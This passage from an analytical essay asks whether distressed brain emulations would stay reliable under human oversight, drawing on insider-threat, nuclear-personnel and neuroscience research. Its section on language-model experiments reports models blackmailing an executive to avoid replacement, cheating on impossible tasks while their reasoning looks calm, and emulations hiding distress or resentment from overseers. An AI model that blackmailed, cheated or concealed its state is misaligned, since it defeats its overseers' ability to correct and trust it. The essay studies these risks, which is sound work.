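Distress can make a well-meaning mind do its job badly. A 2014 meta-analysis by the psychologist Jonathan Roiser and colleagues found that depressed people scored 0.34 to 0.65 standard deviations below healthy people on tests of attention, memory and planning. Some of the gap remained after their mood had recovered. If an emulation that approves changes to a water company's control software became depressed, it might skim a change that it would once have read closely, and let a fault through. A second reviewer would probably catch the mistake, unless that reviewer was a copy of the same donor and had become depressed for the same reason.

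Distress can also give a mind a reason to break the rules. It raises G, the gain a selfish copy would get from betraying its overseers, because escape would bring relief as well as freedom. It also lowers L, the value of the life the copy would lose if its overseers caught it. If the copy expects only more misery, L falls below zero and the copy would rather be deleted than keep running. Pausing it and promising to run it again might reassure a contented copy, but would make things worse with a miserable one.

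Some people retaliate long after they have lost any chance of escaping or improving their situation. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe a company that fired its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he launched hacking attacks against it. He blamed the abrupt, rude and angry way its security staff had treated him.

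Distress can also make the donor's past a poor guide to the emulation's behavior. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army who spied for South Africa, told an interviewer that he had been "a real mess for about three years" after his mother died suddenly and his wife developed cancer, and that he did most of his spying during his wife's illness. Spies have reasons to offer sympathetic explanations, and Dolce may have been willing to spy anyway. But if he was telling the truth, a background check on his calmer years would have missed the risk. An emulation's overseers could have the same problem on a larger scale, because no donor's record includes seven years alone. They might design their checks around the donor's old weaknesses and miss those the emulation had developed since.

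A distressed mind may also hide its distress. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, flew an airliner into the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. Doctors had declared him unfit to work, but he had not told the airline. French investigators thought he probably feared losing his career as a pilot. An emulation that expected its overseers to delete it for admitting distress would have a stronger motive to stay silent than Lubitz did. Its silence would also hide any other effects of the distress on its judgement or loyalty.

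Finally, distress may change what someone values, and the change may outlast the distress. The tenth edition of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases included a diagnosis called "enduring personality change after catastrophic experience", for people changed by events such as torture or long captivity. Its signs included a hostile or distrustful attitude to the world that lasted at least two years. An emulation changed in this way might feel well after its overseers improved its conditions but still not share their goals.

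Such changes seem to be rare, even after severe treatment. More than 4,000 American prisoners came home from the Korean War, some after nearly three years in camps where they faced hunger, cold and political lessons. Army researchers judged that about 15% of the men they studied had collaborated with their captors in some way. Far fewer changed their allegiance. Only 21 Americans, about half of one per cent, refused to go home at the end of the war, and most of them later returned to the United States.

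### Breakdown and resentment

Shaw and Sellers compare several insiders, people who used their authorised access to harm their own organisation. Two of them show the difference between breakdown and resentment. Aaron Alexis, a former sailor working for a military contractor, shot 12 people dead at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. He had told police that people were following him and sending vibrations into his body. Benedict Arnold, an American general in the Revolutionary War, was lucid throughout. He thought that Congress and his fellow officers had cheated him, and he complained in bitter letters. In 1780 he obtained command of the fort at West Point and secretly arranged to surrender it to the British. Shaw and Sellers note that George Washington apparently had no idea how disaffected he was. The plot failed largely by luck, when militiamen stopped Arnold's British contact on his way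 back with papers from Arnold.

| | Breakdown | Resentment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual source | More stress than the mind can bear | Treatment that the mind considers unjust |
| Conduct | Erratic, often worse at every task | Steady, often as good as before |
| Ability to plan | Usually reduced | Intact |
| What overseers would notice | Odd messages, missed work, distress | Perhaps some complaints, then perhaps nothing |
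| Effect of restarting from an old backup | Ends the episode, which may recur in the same conditions | Removes the grievance until the new copy learns what happened to the old one |

The distinction is not absolute. Alexis complained of discrimination as well as persecution, and he was organised enough to buy a shotgun and practise with it for hours. Arnold was deeply in debt, and the British paid him. A long breakdown can also leave a person with a grievance if they blame someone for it.

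For overseers, resentment is a worse problem than psychosis. An emulation having a psychotic episode might do a lot of damage if it controlled something dangerous, but it would struggle to keep up a deception for months. A resentful one could do good work, answer questions pleasantly and wait until nobody was checking. If it ran at 1,000 times human speed, a weekend would give it seven years to prepare.

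A careful choice of donor might even make resentment more likely. People with a strong sense of fairness make good donors on most accounts of why emulations would be safe, but they are also the most likely to object if overseers delete copies for convenience. Such an emulation could turn against its overseers without any change in the values it got from its donor. If so, the fault would lie in how the overseers treated it, and tests of its mental health would find nothing wrong.

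### What studies of insiders have found

Governments have for decades studied employees who betray them, and in 2015 Shaw and Sellers organised the findings into a "critical path" in the CIA's journal. Someone starts with a predisposition, such as a psychiatric disorder, a difficult personality or a history of breaking rules. Stress at home, at work or over money then aggravates this weakness. The person begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues, and the organisation ignores the signs or responds clumsily. These factors tend to appear in roughly that order, and the risk grows as they accumulate.

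The figures fit the idea that distress comes before betrayal. In a 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 78% of insiders had experienced at least one bad event at work, such as a poor review, before they first contacted a foreign government, and 92% had by the time they handed over secrets. In one group of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had alcohol problems. In another set of cases, dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the acts of sabotage against critical computer systems.

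But these researchers started with people who had already offended, and most employees have a bad event at work sooner or later. Suppose 1 employee in 10,000 becomes a spy, and half of the loyal employees also have a bad event over the same period. Learning that someone has had such an event would then raise their chance of becoming a spy from 1 in 10,000 to less than 2 in 10,000. Shaw and Sellers accept that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to offend, and that nobody has shown that the method can predict who will. They also claim that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile acts against their organisations. This is hard to test, because anyone who does is likely to look maladjusted afterwards.

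The path suggests that overseers of emulations would have the most influence over stress. An employer causes only some of its employees' stress, which can also come from events such as divorce or cancer. Overseers would control almost everything that happened to an emulation, so they could prevent more of its stress than any employer can. But a careless policy would put every copy under the same stress at once.

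### Nuclear weapons staff

The US armed forces try to remove unreliable people before they do any harm. Everyone who works with nuclear weapons must qualify for the Personnel Reliability Program and stay qualified. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) requires staff to report any problems of their own that could affect their reliability, and requires supervisors and colleagues to watch for such problems too. A certifying official can permanently remove someone just because the official has lost confidence in them, according to ClearanceJobs (2025), a recruitment site for people with security clearances.

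Herbert Abrams, who studied the risk of nuclear accidents, published the Pentagon's removal figures in the 1980s. In 1977 the programme covered about 119,000 people and permanently removed 4,973 of them, or 4.2%. By the end of the 1980s the rate had fallen to about 3%. Drug abuse accounted for a little over a quarter of the 1977 removals. Another quarter involved mental or physical conditions or aberrant behaviour, and somewhat under a fifth involved contempt for the law or authority. These last two groups correspond very roughly to breakdown and resentment.

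All of these people had already passed a screening. Without the drug and alcohol cases, which might not apply to an emulation, the rate for 1977 was about 2.8%. At that yearly risk, an emulation would have a 90% chance of failing the programme's standards within 82 subjective years, or about one month of real time at 1,000 times human speed. That is probably too pessimistic, because many nuclear staff were very young and people tend to become more stable with age.

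Most of the people removed had also done nothing to endanger a weapon, and commanders were supposed to err on the side of caution. The US Department of Energy ran a similar scheme for its own nuclear staff. According to its report *Personnel Security Assurance Program*, generally fewer than 5% of each year's removals from 1992 to 2000 came from conduct that cast doubt on someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most were for administrative reasons, such as an employee retiring or the department reclassifying a job. So the Pentagon's figures give some idea of how often careful managers lose confidence in people they have screened, but much less idea of how often those people would have done harm.

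### Why most distressed people remain reliable

People with severe mental illness commit a small share of violent crimes. Seena Fazel and Martin Grann compared Sweden's hospital and crime registers over 13 years and attributed 5.2% of violent crimes to these patients. A later Swedish study found that 8.5% of people who had schizophrenia but did not abuse drugs or alcohol had committed a violent crime, compared with 5.3% of the general population. After adjustment for other differences, their odds were about 1.2 times as high. Among people with schizophrenia who did abuse drugs or alcohol, the figure was 27.6%. Operators would not have to give an emulation simulated drugs or alcohol, so this higher figure might not apply to it.

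The 5.2% figure is small partly because severe mental illness is uncommon. If a proportion p of a population is ill, and the ill are r times as likely to offend, then the illness accounts for a share of crime equal to p(r − 1)/(1 + p(r − 1)). With p at 2% and r at 4, close to what Fazel and Grann found before adjusting for anything else, the share is about 6%. If bad conditions made half of all emulations ill and r stayed the same, the share would be 60%, and total misconduct would be 2.5 times as high as in a healthy population. That is a serious increase, but far short of the general collapse that Dourado describes. The increase would matter most if the healthy rate was already high, or if each offence could be catastrophic.

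Violence is also only one kind of misconduct, and perhaps not the one overseers should worry about most. Researchers study it because the police record it, but we know much less about how often depressed people lie at work or cut corners.

Airline pilots provide better evidence about reliability in a job where failure can kill people. In a 2016 anonymous Harvard survey, 12.6% of the 1,848 pilots who completed a depression questionnaire met its threshold, and 4.1% reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. Depressed pilots may have been more likely to answer, so the true figures could be lower. Even so, thousands of depressed pilots must be flying safely, since investigators have attributed only a handful of airliner crashes to a pilot's deliberate act.

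Prisoners of war have stayed loyal and kept their values under much worse conditions, even when torture broke down their conduct for a time. North Vietnamese interrogators tortured many captured American airmen until they signed false confessions, but some of the same men then refused offers of early release because others had been captive for longer. In a study of Air Force prisoners after their return, about 61% thought they had benefited psychologically from captivity.

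But both groups had a lot of support. A depressed pilot has a colleague in the next seat, a checklist and a home to go to, and the prisoners in Vietnam risked punishment to tap messages to one another through the walls. These cases suggest that distress alone rarely makes people untrustworthy. They are weaker evidence about an emulation that runs alone, because almost nobody has stayed reliable for years without any of this support.

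### Is a mind that complains safer?

An emulation's capacity for distress might be useful, because a mind that suffers usually complains, which gives its overseers a chance to act. An AI with nothing like distress might work smoothly until it turned on its operators.

Insider cases give this some support. According to Shaw and Sellers, 80% of the offenders in one study had already come to their organisation's attention for problems such as lateness, arguments or security violations. In a study of attacks on banks and financial companies, other people knew specific details of the attacker's plans or activities in 31% of cases. But warnings help only if someone acts on them. Before the Army analyst Chelsea Manning gave a huge number of secret documents to WikiLeaks in 2010, a supervisor had recommended discharging her and psychological staff had advised against deploying her, but the Army deployed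 her anyway. After a violent episode, it took away her weapon but let her keep her access to secret material.

The bigger difficulty is that an emulation may decide not to complain. Let h be the chance that its overseers respond to a complaint by helping, R the value of that help to the emulation, d the chance that they delete it, and L the value to it of staying alive. If it cares only about itself, it gains by complaining when hR is greater than dL. If the overseers always delete troubled copies, h is zero, so every copy that still wants to live is better off staying silent. A copy in total despair, for which L is negative, would complain anyway. The overseers would therefore hear from the copies that had given up and not from the lucid, resentful ones with plans for the future.

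Deleting the copies that complain would also make the remaining ones look healthier than they are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 copies are distressed and half of those admit it. If the overseers delete the 50 that admit it and replace them with fresh copies, the complaints stop. But the other 50 distressed copies are still running and hiding their distress, and they have now seen that copies that admit it are deleted.

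People behave much as this predicts when they could lose their job for being honest. In a survey of 3,765 American pilots by the physician William Hoffman and colleagues, 56% had avoided medical care for fear of losing their medical certificate, and 27% had withheld or misreported information on a health questionnaire. The nuclear programme tries to reduce this fear by suspending people before it considers removing them. According to ClearanceJobs, if someone shows signs of being suicidal, an official can suspend them for up to three months while doctors assess them, and can extend the suspension to a year. They may then go back to work. The equivalent for an emulation would be a rest or an easier job, with a believable promise that asking for it would not end the emulation's existence.

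### Experiments on language models

Nobody can raise or lower an emulation's despair and count how often it cheats, but researchers have done something similar with language models. These models learn from text and do not copy anyone's brain, and a state inside one need not be felt to affect what it does. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions and recorded the internal activity typical of each. They then strengthened or weakened these patterns while the model worked. In one test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had evidence that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate and strengthening "calm" lowered it, and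 the same happened with cheating on impossible programming tasks. Moderate anger also led to more blackmail, but under strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage, which looks a little like the difference between resentment and breakdown. For *Breaking Bad* (2026), Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues derived a pattern from stories about tasks going badly, none of which mentioned cheating. In the model Qwen3.6-27B, weakening this pattern cut cheating on one impossible task from 97% to 39%, and strengthening it raised cheating on another from 41% to 87%. Yet 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which other runs cheated, so the state made cheating more likely but not inevitable.

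Anthropic's most worrying result for overseers is that strengthening the "desperate" pattern sometimes made the model cheat more while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, retrained a model that expressed despair when users kept rejecting its answers, and cut its highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. Their tests suggest that the internal state weakened too, but they warn that a more capable model might learn only to hide it. Negative states don't always make models less safe. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, found that a mildly negative mood cut the risk of unsafe answers by 52.7% in a small model. Agitation may matter more than unhappiness. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that raising arousal cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to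 5%, though the steering was strong enough to make many answers abnormal. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's emotion patterns do not reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. Language models can also react to temptation quite differently from people. In *GAIN* (2026), a test of decisions about imperfect rules, offering people personal gain raised how often they broke the rules from 10.9% to 20.1%, while leading models such as GPT-5 almost never broke them. An emulation would presumably react more like the people.

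## Is it feeling that makes emulations fragile, and could it be removed?

Claude may have felt nothing when the "desperate" pattern made it cheat more. Distress could likewise make emulations harder to trust even if they felt nothing, though they would suffer only if they were sentient.

### Why an unfeeling copy could still break down

Hanson wrote in 1994 that an emulation "must act just as if it feels", because it must act like the original brain. Despair, like depression, arises from the brain's ordinary rules, which a faithful emulation would also follow. Feeling might affect neurons in some way that no program could reproduce, but then a faithful emulation would be impossible.

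Chalmers (2014) makes the same point with a thought experiment in *Mind Uploading*. Tiny machines replace a person's neurons one at a time, and each responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. The person's behaviour doesn't change at any step, so the resulting artificial brain behaves, and breaks down, as the original would have.

If an emulation lied to its overseers, they would really be misled, even if its misery were only simulated, because its messages and commands would leave the computer. The simulated misery itself might hurt nobody, just as a simulated storm damages no real roofs. Dennett (1978) pointed out that a computer model of hurricanes could generate thousands of storm histories, but only by calculating what some theory implies.

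Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires or motives. It might not even have beliefs, because part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to produce action. We would then have "giant calculators" that did nothing on their own and that nobody knew how to control.

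This argument works best against an emulation built from a wiring diagram alone. Mandelbaum points out that such a diagram leaves out neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, though antidepressants act on serotonin and not on the wiring. An emulation without neuromodulators would not behave like its donor, and so would not be faithful. One that reproduced their effects would send the same commands to its muscles as the donor's brain, and would work or refuse to work as the donor would. Philosophers might not call its motive a desire, but its overseers would still have to deal with the refusal.

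Whether a faithful emulation would feel anything depends on what makes a state conscious. Functionalists say it is the state's causal role, which software could reproduce. Chalmers leans towards this view because he finds it implausible that, as a machine replaced a person's neurons one by one, consciousness would vanish with a single replacement or gradually fade without the person noticing. Biological theorists say that consciousness depends on the machinery of living brains. Ned Block, for example, points to experiments in which people glimpse twelve letters and seem to see them all, but can name only three or four. He takes this as evidence that being conscious is more than being available for the rest of the mind to use. Mandelbaum thinks the biological theory is still a serious possibility but doesn't claim that it is true.

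In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg suggests that we may need to build a human emulation and ask it whether it feels conscious and is in pain. But a faithful emulation would say it was conscious even if it felt nothing, because its donor would have said so. If it said it wasn't conscious, that would be more informative, but the most likely explanation would be a copying error.

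### What feeling would add

If emulations are sentient, making one miserable would be wrong as well as risky. Sandberg told Live Science that a suffering emulation is "as bad as a human suffering", and that when in doubt we should assume emulations have feelings and rights. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. According to Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, this means treating an emulated animal like the real one unless there is evidence against it, such as electrical activity quite unlike a real brain's. Applied to people, the principle would give the most faithful emulations the strongest claim to good treatment, and these are also the ones supporters most want to trust.

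The expected suffering could be large even for someone who doubts that emulations feel. A thousand copies running at 1,000 times human speed would live through about 2,700 subjective years in one day. If they were all miserable, and there was a 10% chance that they were sentient, the expected felt distress would be about 270 years per day.

If overseers made a sentient emulation suffer, it would also have a justified grievance, and other people might reasonably take its side. An unfeeling emulation could resent its overseers too, but it would be wrong to think that they had made it suffer. A technician who believed that a copy was in agony might help it escape, whether or not it felt anything.

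Finally, sentience would be a reason not to control distressed emulations by force. If emulations felt nothing, overseers could treat distress as a fault and restrain, reset or rewrite any copy that showed it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that confining an AI, surveilling it or changing its goals could each seriously wrong it if it merits moral consideration, and that even a small chance that it has its own interests is enough to merit that consideration. In the paper's fictional case, a laboratory averages thousands of volunteers' brain scans to make an emulation called Emma. She goes through the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before her thoughts become as coherent as those of someone dreaming or psychotic. The paper doesn't claim that ethical alignment is impossible, but it recommends delaying such systems until developers can align them ethically.

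### Virtual painkillers

Builders could make an emulation more stable only by changing how its mind works, whether functionalists or biological theorists are right about feeling. If feelings come with the way a mind works, as functionalists think, builders couldn't remove only the feelings from a competent mind. If biological theorists are right, an emulation has no feelings to remove and would still break down.

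Sandberg has proposed an edit of this kind. In a talk described in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he suggested that researchers should give virtual painkillers to virtual mice. He told Ars Technica that these might be "way better than real painkillers", because the software could leave out the signals that correspond to pain.

Software could change the receptors in an emulation's pain circuits and leave the rest alone, which a drug can't do. Opioids relieve pain by acting on receptors in the brain and spinal cord, but they also act on the same receptors in the gut, which causes constipation, and in the part of the brainstem that controls breathing, which is why an overdose can kill.

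But some side effects occur because one circuit does several jobs, and more precise targeting can't prevent those. Leaving out signals from the body may not be enough either, because some pain starts inside the brain, as amputees with painful phantom limbs show. In IEET's *The Technological Elimination of Pain is Both Feasible and Possible*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that pain probably hurts because of the mind's unconscious representation of damage or danger to the body, which involves areas including the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain. Builders might have to change that representation as well.

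Pain is also only one kind of suffering, as Ars Technica points out. A painkiller would do little for an emulation that felt lonely or dreaded deletion during seven subjective years alone. To remove those feelings, builders would have to alter the systems that make a person care about anything. People who have lost parts of these systems provide the best available evidence of what else an emulation might lose.

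### People who don't mind pain

Pain asymbolia is a rare condition in which people feel pain but don't mind it. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who developed it after brain damage that included the insula in every case. Their sense of touch was normal, but they didn't pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body, and they seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. They also didn't react properly to threatening gestures.

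The philosopher Colin Klein argues that people with asymbolia have lost a general concern for their own bodies, which would explain why they ignore threats as well as pain. If he is right, making an emulation indifferent to pain might also make it indifferent to other dangers. But six people with brain damage, who often had other symptoms too, are weak evidence.

People born unable to feel pain seem to keep much of their ability to recognise it in others. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 such people. The participants recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as the comparison group did, but they tended to underestimate how much other people's injuries would hurt, especially when they couldn't see or hear the victim's reaction. So an emulation whose body never hurt might still notice when someone else was in pain, though it might misjudge an accident it had only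 read about.

### Good reasoning and bad decisions

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps connect emotions to decisions. People who damage it as adults often keep their intelligence and memory but manage their jobs, money and relationships badly. The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks this is because they no longer get the gut feelings that steer other people away from bad choices.

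His colleague Antoine Bechara tested this with a card game in which players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but occasional large penalties leave the player $250 behind after every ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card and leave the player $250 ahead after every ten. In a 1997 experiment, healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad deck, and started avoiding those decks before they could explain why. The six patients never showed this anticipatory sweating. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

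It isn't clear that missing emotions caused these bad choices. The bad decks look better at first because their penalties come later, so players have to change their minds. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with similar damage did as well as healthy people. The patients who chose badly may simply have had trouble unlearning a first impression. That would still be a problem in an emulation that had to notice when a trusted supplier had started to cheat.

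The same damage affects moral judgement. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave six such patients a set of moral dilemmas, including some about whether to kill one person with their own hands to save several. The patients approved of this much more often than other people did. Some philosophers would agree with them, but overseers who had chosen a donor for her horror of killing would not want their edits to remove it.

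Removing some emotion doesn't necessarily make a person calm, either. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel also had patients play a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers, the angrier choice, more often than healthy players did. A similar edit that went wrong might make an emulation more resentful.

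The age at which the damage happens also matters. Patients injured as adults can usually still explain what is right and wrong, even when they don't act on it. Steven Anderson and colleagues studied two adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old, and found that they had never properly learned moral rules. An emulation would start with the values its donor had learned, so it might resemble the patients injured as adults. But a fast emulation could live for centuries after the edit, and might gradually forget a lesson that no longer came with any feeling.

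### Other people's distress

People with psychopathy are often fearless, and they lack guilt and sympathy. In 1997 James Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 others, and measured how much they sweated. The two groups reacted about equally to threatening and neutral pictures, but the psychopathic prisoners reacted less to pictures of people in distress.

This doesn't prove that the weak reaction caused their crimes. Psychologists diagnose psychopathy partly from callous behaviour, so some connection was almost guaranteed. The reaction may also not be completely absent. In a 2013 brain-scanning study by Harma Meffert and colleagues, psychopathic offenders responded less than other men to videos of people being hurt or comforted, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the videos felt. An emulation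 with blunted sympathy might pass a test in which its overseers asked about other people's feelings, but not think about those feelings at work.

Experiments with paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) are closer to what Sandberg suggests, because the volunteers were healthy and the researchers chose at random who got the drug. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes one in which students took either 1,000 milligrams or a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. They then heard short blasts of noise at 75 to 105 decibels. Students who had taken the drug judged the blasts less unpleasant, both for themselves and for other people, and reported less distress and concern about others who had to hear them.

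The drug also seems to reduce sympathy with good news. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019), in *A Social Analgesic?*, found that people who had taken 1,000 milligrams felt less pleasure and warmth when they read about other people's happy experiences, though they could still tell that the people in the stories were happy. This resembles the dissociation in Meffert's study, since the drug seemed to weaken the feeling more than the understanding.

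No published study seems to have failed to repeat the paracetamol results, but that may only mean few people have tried. The same team ran both experiments, and both relied on people's own ratings rather than on how they treated anyone. The effect on conduct can't be very large. *A pill as a quick solution* (2023) cites an estimate that 23% of American adults take paracetamol in any given week, and nobody has noticed them treating others much worse.

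Sympathy for someone in pain may depend less on where and how it hurts than on how bad it is. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, gave 45 people a fake painkiller that they believed had numbed their right hand, then showed them pictures of other people's left and right hands in pain. If we understand someone's sore hand by using our own sense of touch in that hand, the volunteers should have felt less sympathy for people with injured right hands, but they didn't. There were signs that the treatment reduced their sympathy in general, but these came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance.

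### What it might be safe to blunt

Overseers would want to reduce an emulation's distress, but this evidence suggests that doing so could also weaken its fear, guilt and sympathy, which are forms of distress or depend on it. Those feelings are part of why people think an emulation would share human values.

Adding guilt to the earlier example of a copy that would gain G by betraying its overseers shows the problem. Let R be the extra relief it would get from escaping its misery, and M the guilt it expects to feel if it betrays them. If it is about to be deleted, it has almost nothing else to lose, so it betrays them when G + R is greater than M. Suppose G is 2, R is 5 and M is 10. It stays loyal, because 7 is less than 10. If its overseers cut all its distress by 80%, R falls to 1 and M to 2, and it betrays them, because 3 is greater than 2. If they cut only its misery, R falls but M stays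 at 10, so it is more reliably loyal than before. In this model, cutting every kind of distress equally never makes a disloyal copy loyal.

The safest edits are those that reduce misery without affecting guilt or sympathy. Bodily pain is the best candidate, because an emulation's simulated body doesn't need to send severe pain signals. Judging by people born without pain, removing those signals would probably reduce sympathy only slightly. An emulation that controlled a robot could keep a mild signal to warn it of possible damage to the robot.

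Despair may be another candidate, because its duration makes it dangerous. Suppose an emulation keeps a fraction k of each day's distress until the next day, and new events add an amount s every day. Its distress will settle at s/(1 − k), which is 10s if k is 0.9 and 5s if builders lower k to 0.8. The emulation would still react as strongly as its donor to each event, including the sight of someone else's suffering, but would recover faster. However, it might also get over its guilt before it had made amends.

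Antidepressants can change mood without reducing concern for others. Molly Crockett and colleagues asked volunteers how much they would pay to prevent painful electric shocks. After a placebo, they would pay on average about 35p a shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare a stranger. After a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram, the amounts rose to 60p and 73p. Long-term use may have worse effects. In a 2017 survey of 669 people taking antidepressants, 46% said their emotions felt blunted, though depression itself can cause this.

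Fear looks riskier and harder to remove. In a woman known as S.M., the amygdalae, two small brain structures that help produce fear, no longer work. She handled snakes without fear, although she had said she hated them. Yet when Justin Feinstein and colleagues had her and two similar patients inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, all three panicked, compared with 3 of 12 healthy volunteers. Removing an emulation's ordinary fears might therefore still leave it open to terror if its blood chemistry were badly set. People with damaged amygdalae also trust strangers too readily, so such an emulation would be easy to deceive.

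At least one person seems to have managed without much distress of any kind. In 2019 doctors described a 66-year-old Scottish woman with a rare genetic variation who felt hardly any pain and scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She had worked as a teacher and had a family, and nothing in the report suggested she was callous. She was forgetful, though, and often burned herself without noticing. We can't tell from one case how often such a life would go well. She had also been like this since birth, whereas an emulation would have to adjust to a sudden change.

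An emulation might welcome such a change, as many people choose to take antidepressants. Its operators could let it decide when to start and stop, which would answer some of the objections to altering it by force. But an emulation that could turn off its own despair might have little reason to complain about whatever was causing it.

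## Can selection, care and monitoring keep emulations stable?

Overseers who would rather not edit an emulation's feelings could instead try to keep it stable by choosing a donor who copes unusually well, giving the emulation a decent life, and watching it for signs of trouble. Astronauts and submariners, who pass psychological screening before they leave, provide some evidence about selection. The case for care and monitoring rests mostly on argument, with a few analogies from ordinary workplaces. Any of these safeguards might hide distress instead of reducing it, or give the emulation a reason to distrust its overseers once it found out what they were doing.

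### Who would get copied

Selection would happen even if nobody planned it. Few capable people today would work for bare subsistence, but Hanson thought those who would accept it would keep copying themselves until wages fell to the lowest level any of them could tolerate. He expected the values of the first few "with the most extreme values" to become the most common among emulations.

Suppose one donor in 1,000 would accept such terms, and that donor's copies double ten times while nobody else is copied. The willing copies would then outnumber everyone else by 1,024 to 999. Ten more doublings would bring them to 99.9% of the population. Investors could speed this up by seeking out capable people whose values were already extreme, or easy to change, because their copies would be most likely to repay a loan. Hanson advises people who hope to be among the most copied to ask how much they value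 life when it is "hard and alien", and whether they get along with people like themselves.

At best, this selection process would find people who stay cheerful in conditions that would drive most people to despair. But it selects for wanting to live, and a person can want to live and still be miserable most days. It also favors people who keep working while miserable and don't mention it. So it would remove emulations that refuse bad conditions more reliably than those that suffer in them.

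Overseers could choose emulations for their character before competition determined which ones prevailed. Shulman suggested shaping early emulations "in benevolent directions" through careful selection, testing and cultivation, which fits Eth's idea of picking especially moral donors. But overseers might have few candidates. Scanning would probably destroy the donor's brain, and Sandberg told Live Science that this resembles assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Healthy people with close families would often refuse. Hanson thought many of the first donors might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies or heads were frozen after death in the hope of later revival, if the law made it easier to experiment on their brains. Overseers could not interview these donors and would have to judge their character from whatever records they left.

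### What screening has achieved

American submarine crews in the Second World War are an encouraging case. They were volunteers who had passed medical and psychological examinations, and they spent weeks in cramped boats under attack. In 1947 the Navy doctors I. F. Duff and C. W. Shilling reported 62 psychiatric casualties in about 126,000 man-patrols (one man on one patrol), or roughly 1 in 2,000. If a patrol lasted about 50 days, the risk was around 0.36% per year on patrol.

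The true rate was probably higher, because those figures covered only men who became casualties on patrol, not men who fell ill afterwards, and about a fifth of the men who went on patrol died. Screening also wasn't the only reason the rate was low. Crews usually rested ashore for about two weeks after each patrol while others repaired the boat, some men rotated out each time, and submarine duty was voluntary. Even at 0.36% per year, an emulation running alone at 1,000 times human speed would have about a 25% chance of breaking down in a clock month. That is much lower than the 56% chance at a risk of 1% per year, but still too high for a copy in charge of something dangerous.

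Astronauts go through stricter screening. NASA's psychiatrists look for disorders that would rule an applicant out, and its psychologists look for traits that suit long missions with a small crew. On 89 space shuttle flights between 1981 and 1998, NASA recorded 34 behavioural symptoms, most often anxiety and annoyance, over roughly 4,440 person-days in space. That is about 2.8 per person per year, among people chosen for their stability who were usually away for less than two weeks. A symptom is much less serious than a breakdown, but at the same rate an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would have about 230 symptoms in a calendar month, and its overseers would have to work out which ones mattered.

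Screening also becomes less reliable as a forecast over time. Lisa Nowak passed NASA's selection in 1996 and flew on the shuttle in July 2006. Seven months later, police arrested her after she drove about 900 miles to confront a romantic rival and pepper-sprayed her. One case among a few hundred astronauts is not a bad record, but it came ten years after her selection, and an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through ten years in less than four days.

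NASA doesn't send rejected applicants into space, so nobody knows how much better the chosen astronauts do than the rejected ones would have done. Overseers of emulations could measure how much selection helps by running several donors' emulations in the same conditions and comparing them. But some of those emulations would break down, and a more reliable comparison would require observing more breakdowns.

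### The trouble with choosing for endurance

An emulation might cope well with overwork and deletion because it is unlike most people. Hanson expected competition to remove much of what people ordinarily care about. Emulations would give up any luxury that didn't raise their productivity enough to cover its cost. He thought the desire for children was perhaps the hardest value to change, but it too would be a disadvantage, because raising a child costs far more than copying a trained adult.

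These traits don't make them wicked. Some people take on hard lives out of kindness, and plenty of trustworthy people don't want children. But one reason for trusting emulations was that overseers would have long experience of people like them, and hardly anyone has met a person who would gladly work without rest for a subsistence wage and accept deletion at the end of the shift. If such a person seemed indifferent to their own death, overseers would want to know how they felt about other people's deaths, and they could not learn that by screening for endurance.

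The donor's willingness might not lead the copy to trust its overseers, either. A copy could be pleased to learn that they had picked it for honesty, but if it learned they had picked it because it would put up with anything, it could reasonably ask what they planned to do to it. Overseers could avoid that problem by choosing for character and then providing conditions that an ordinary decent person could bear.

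### What good conditions would involve

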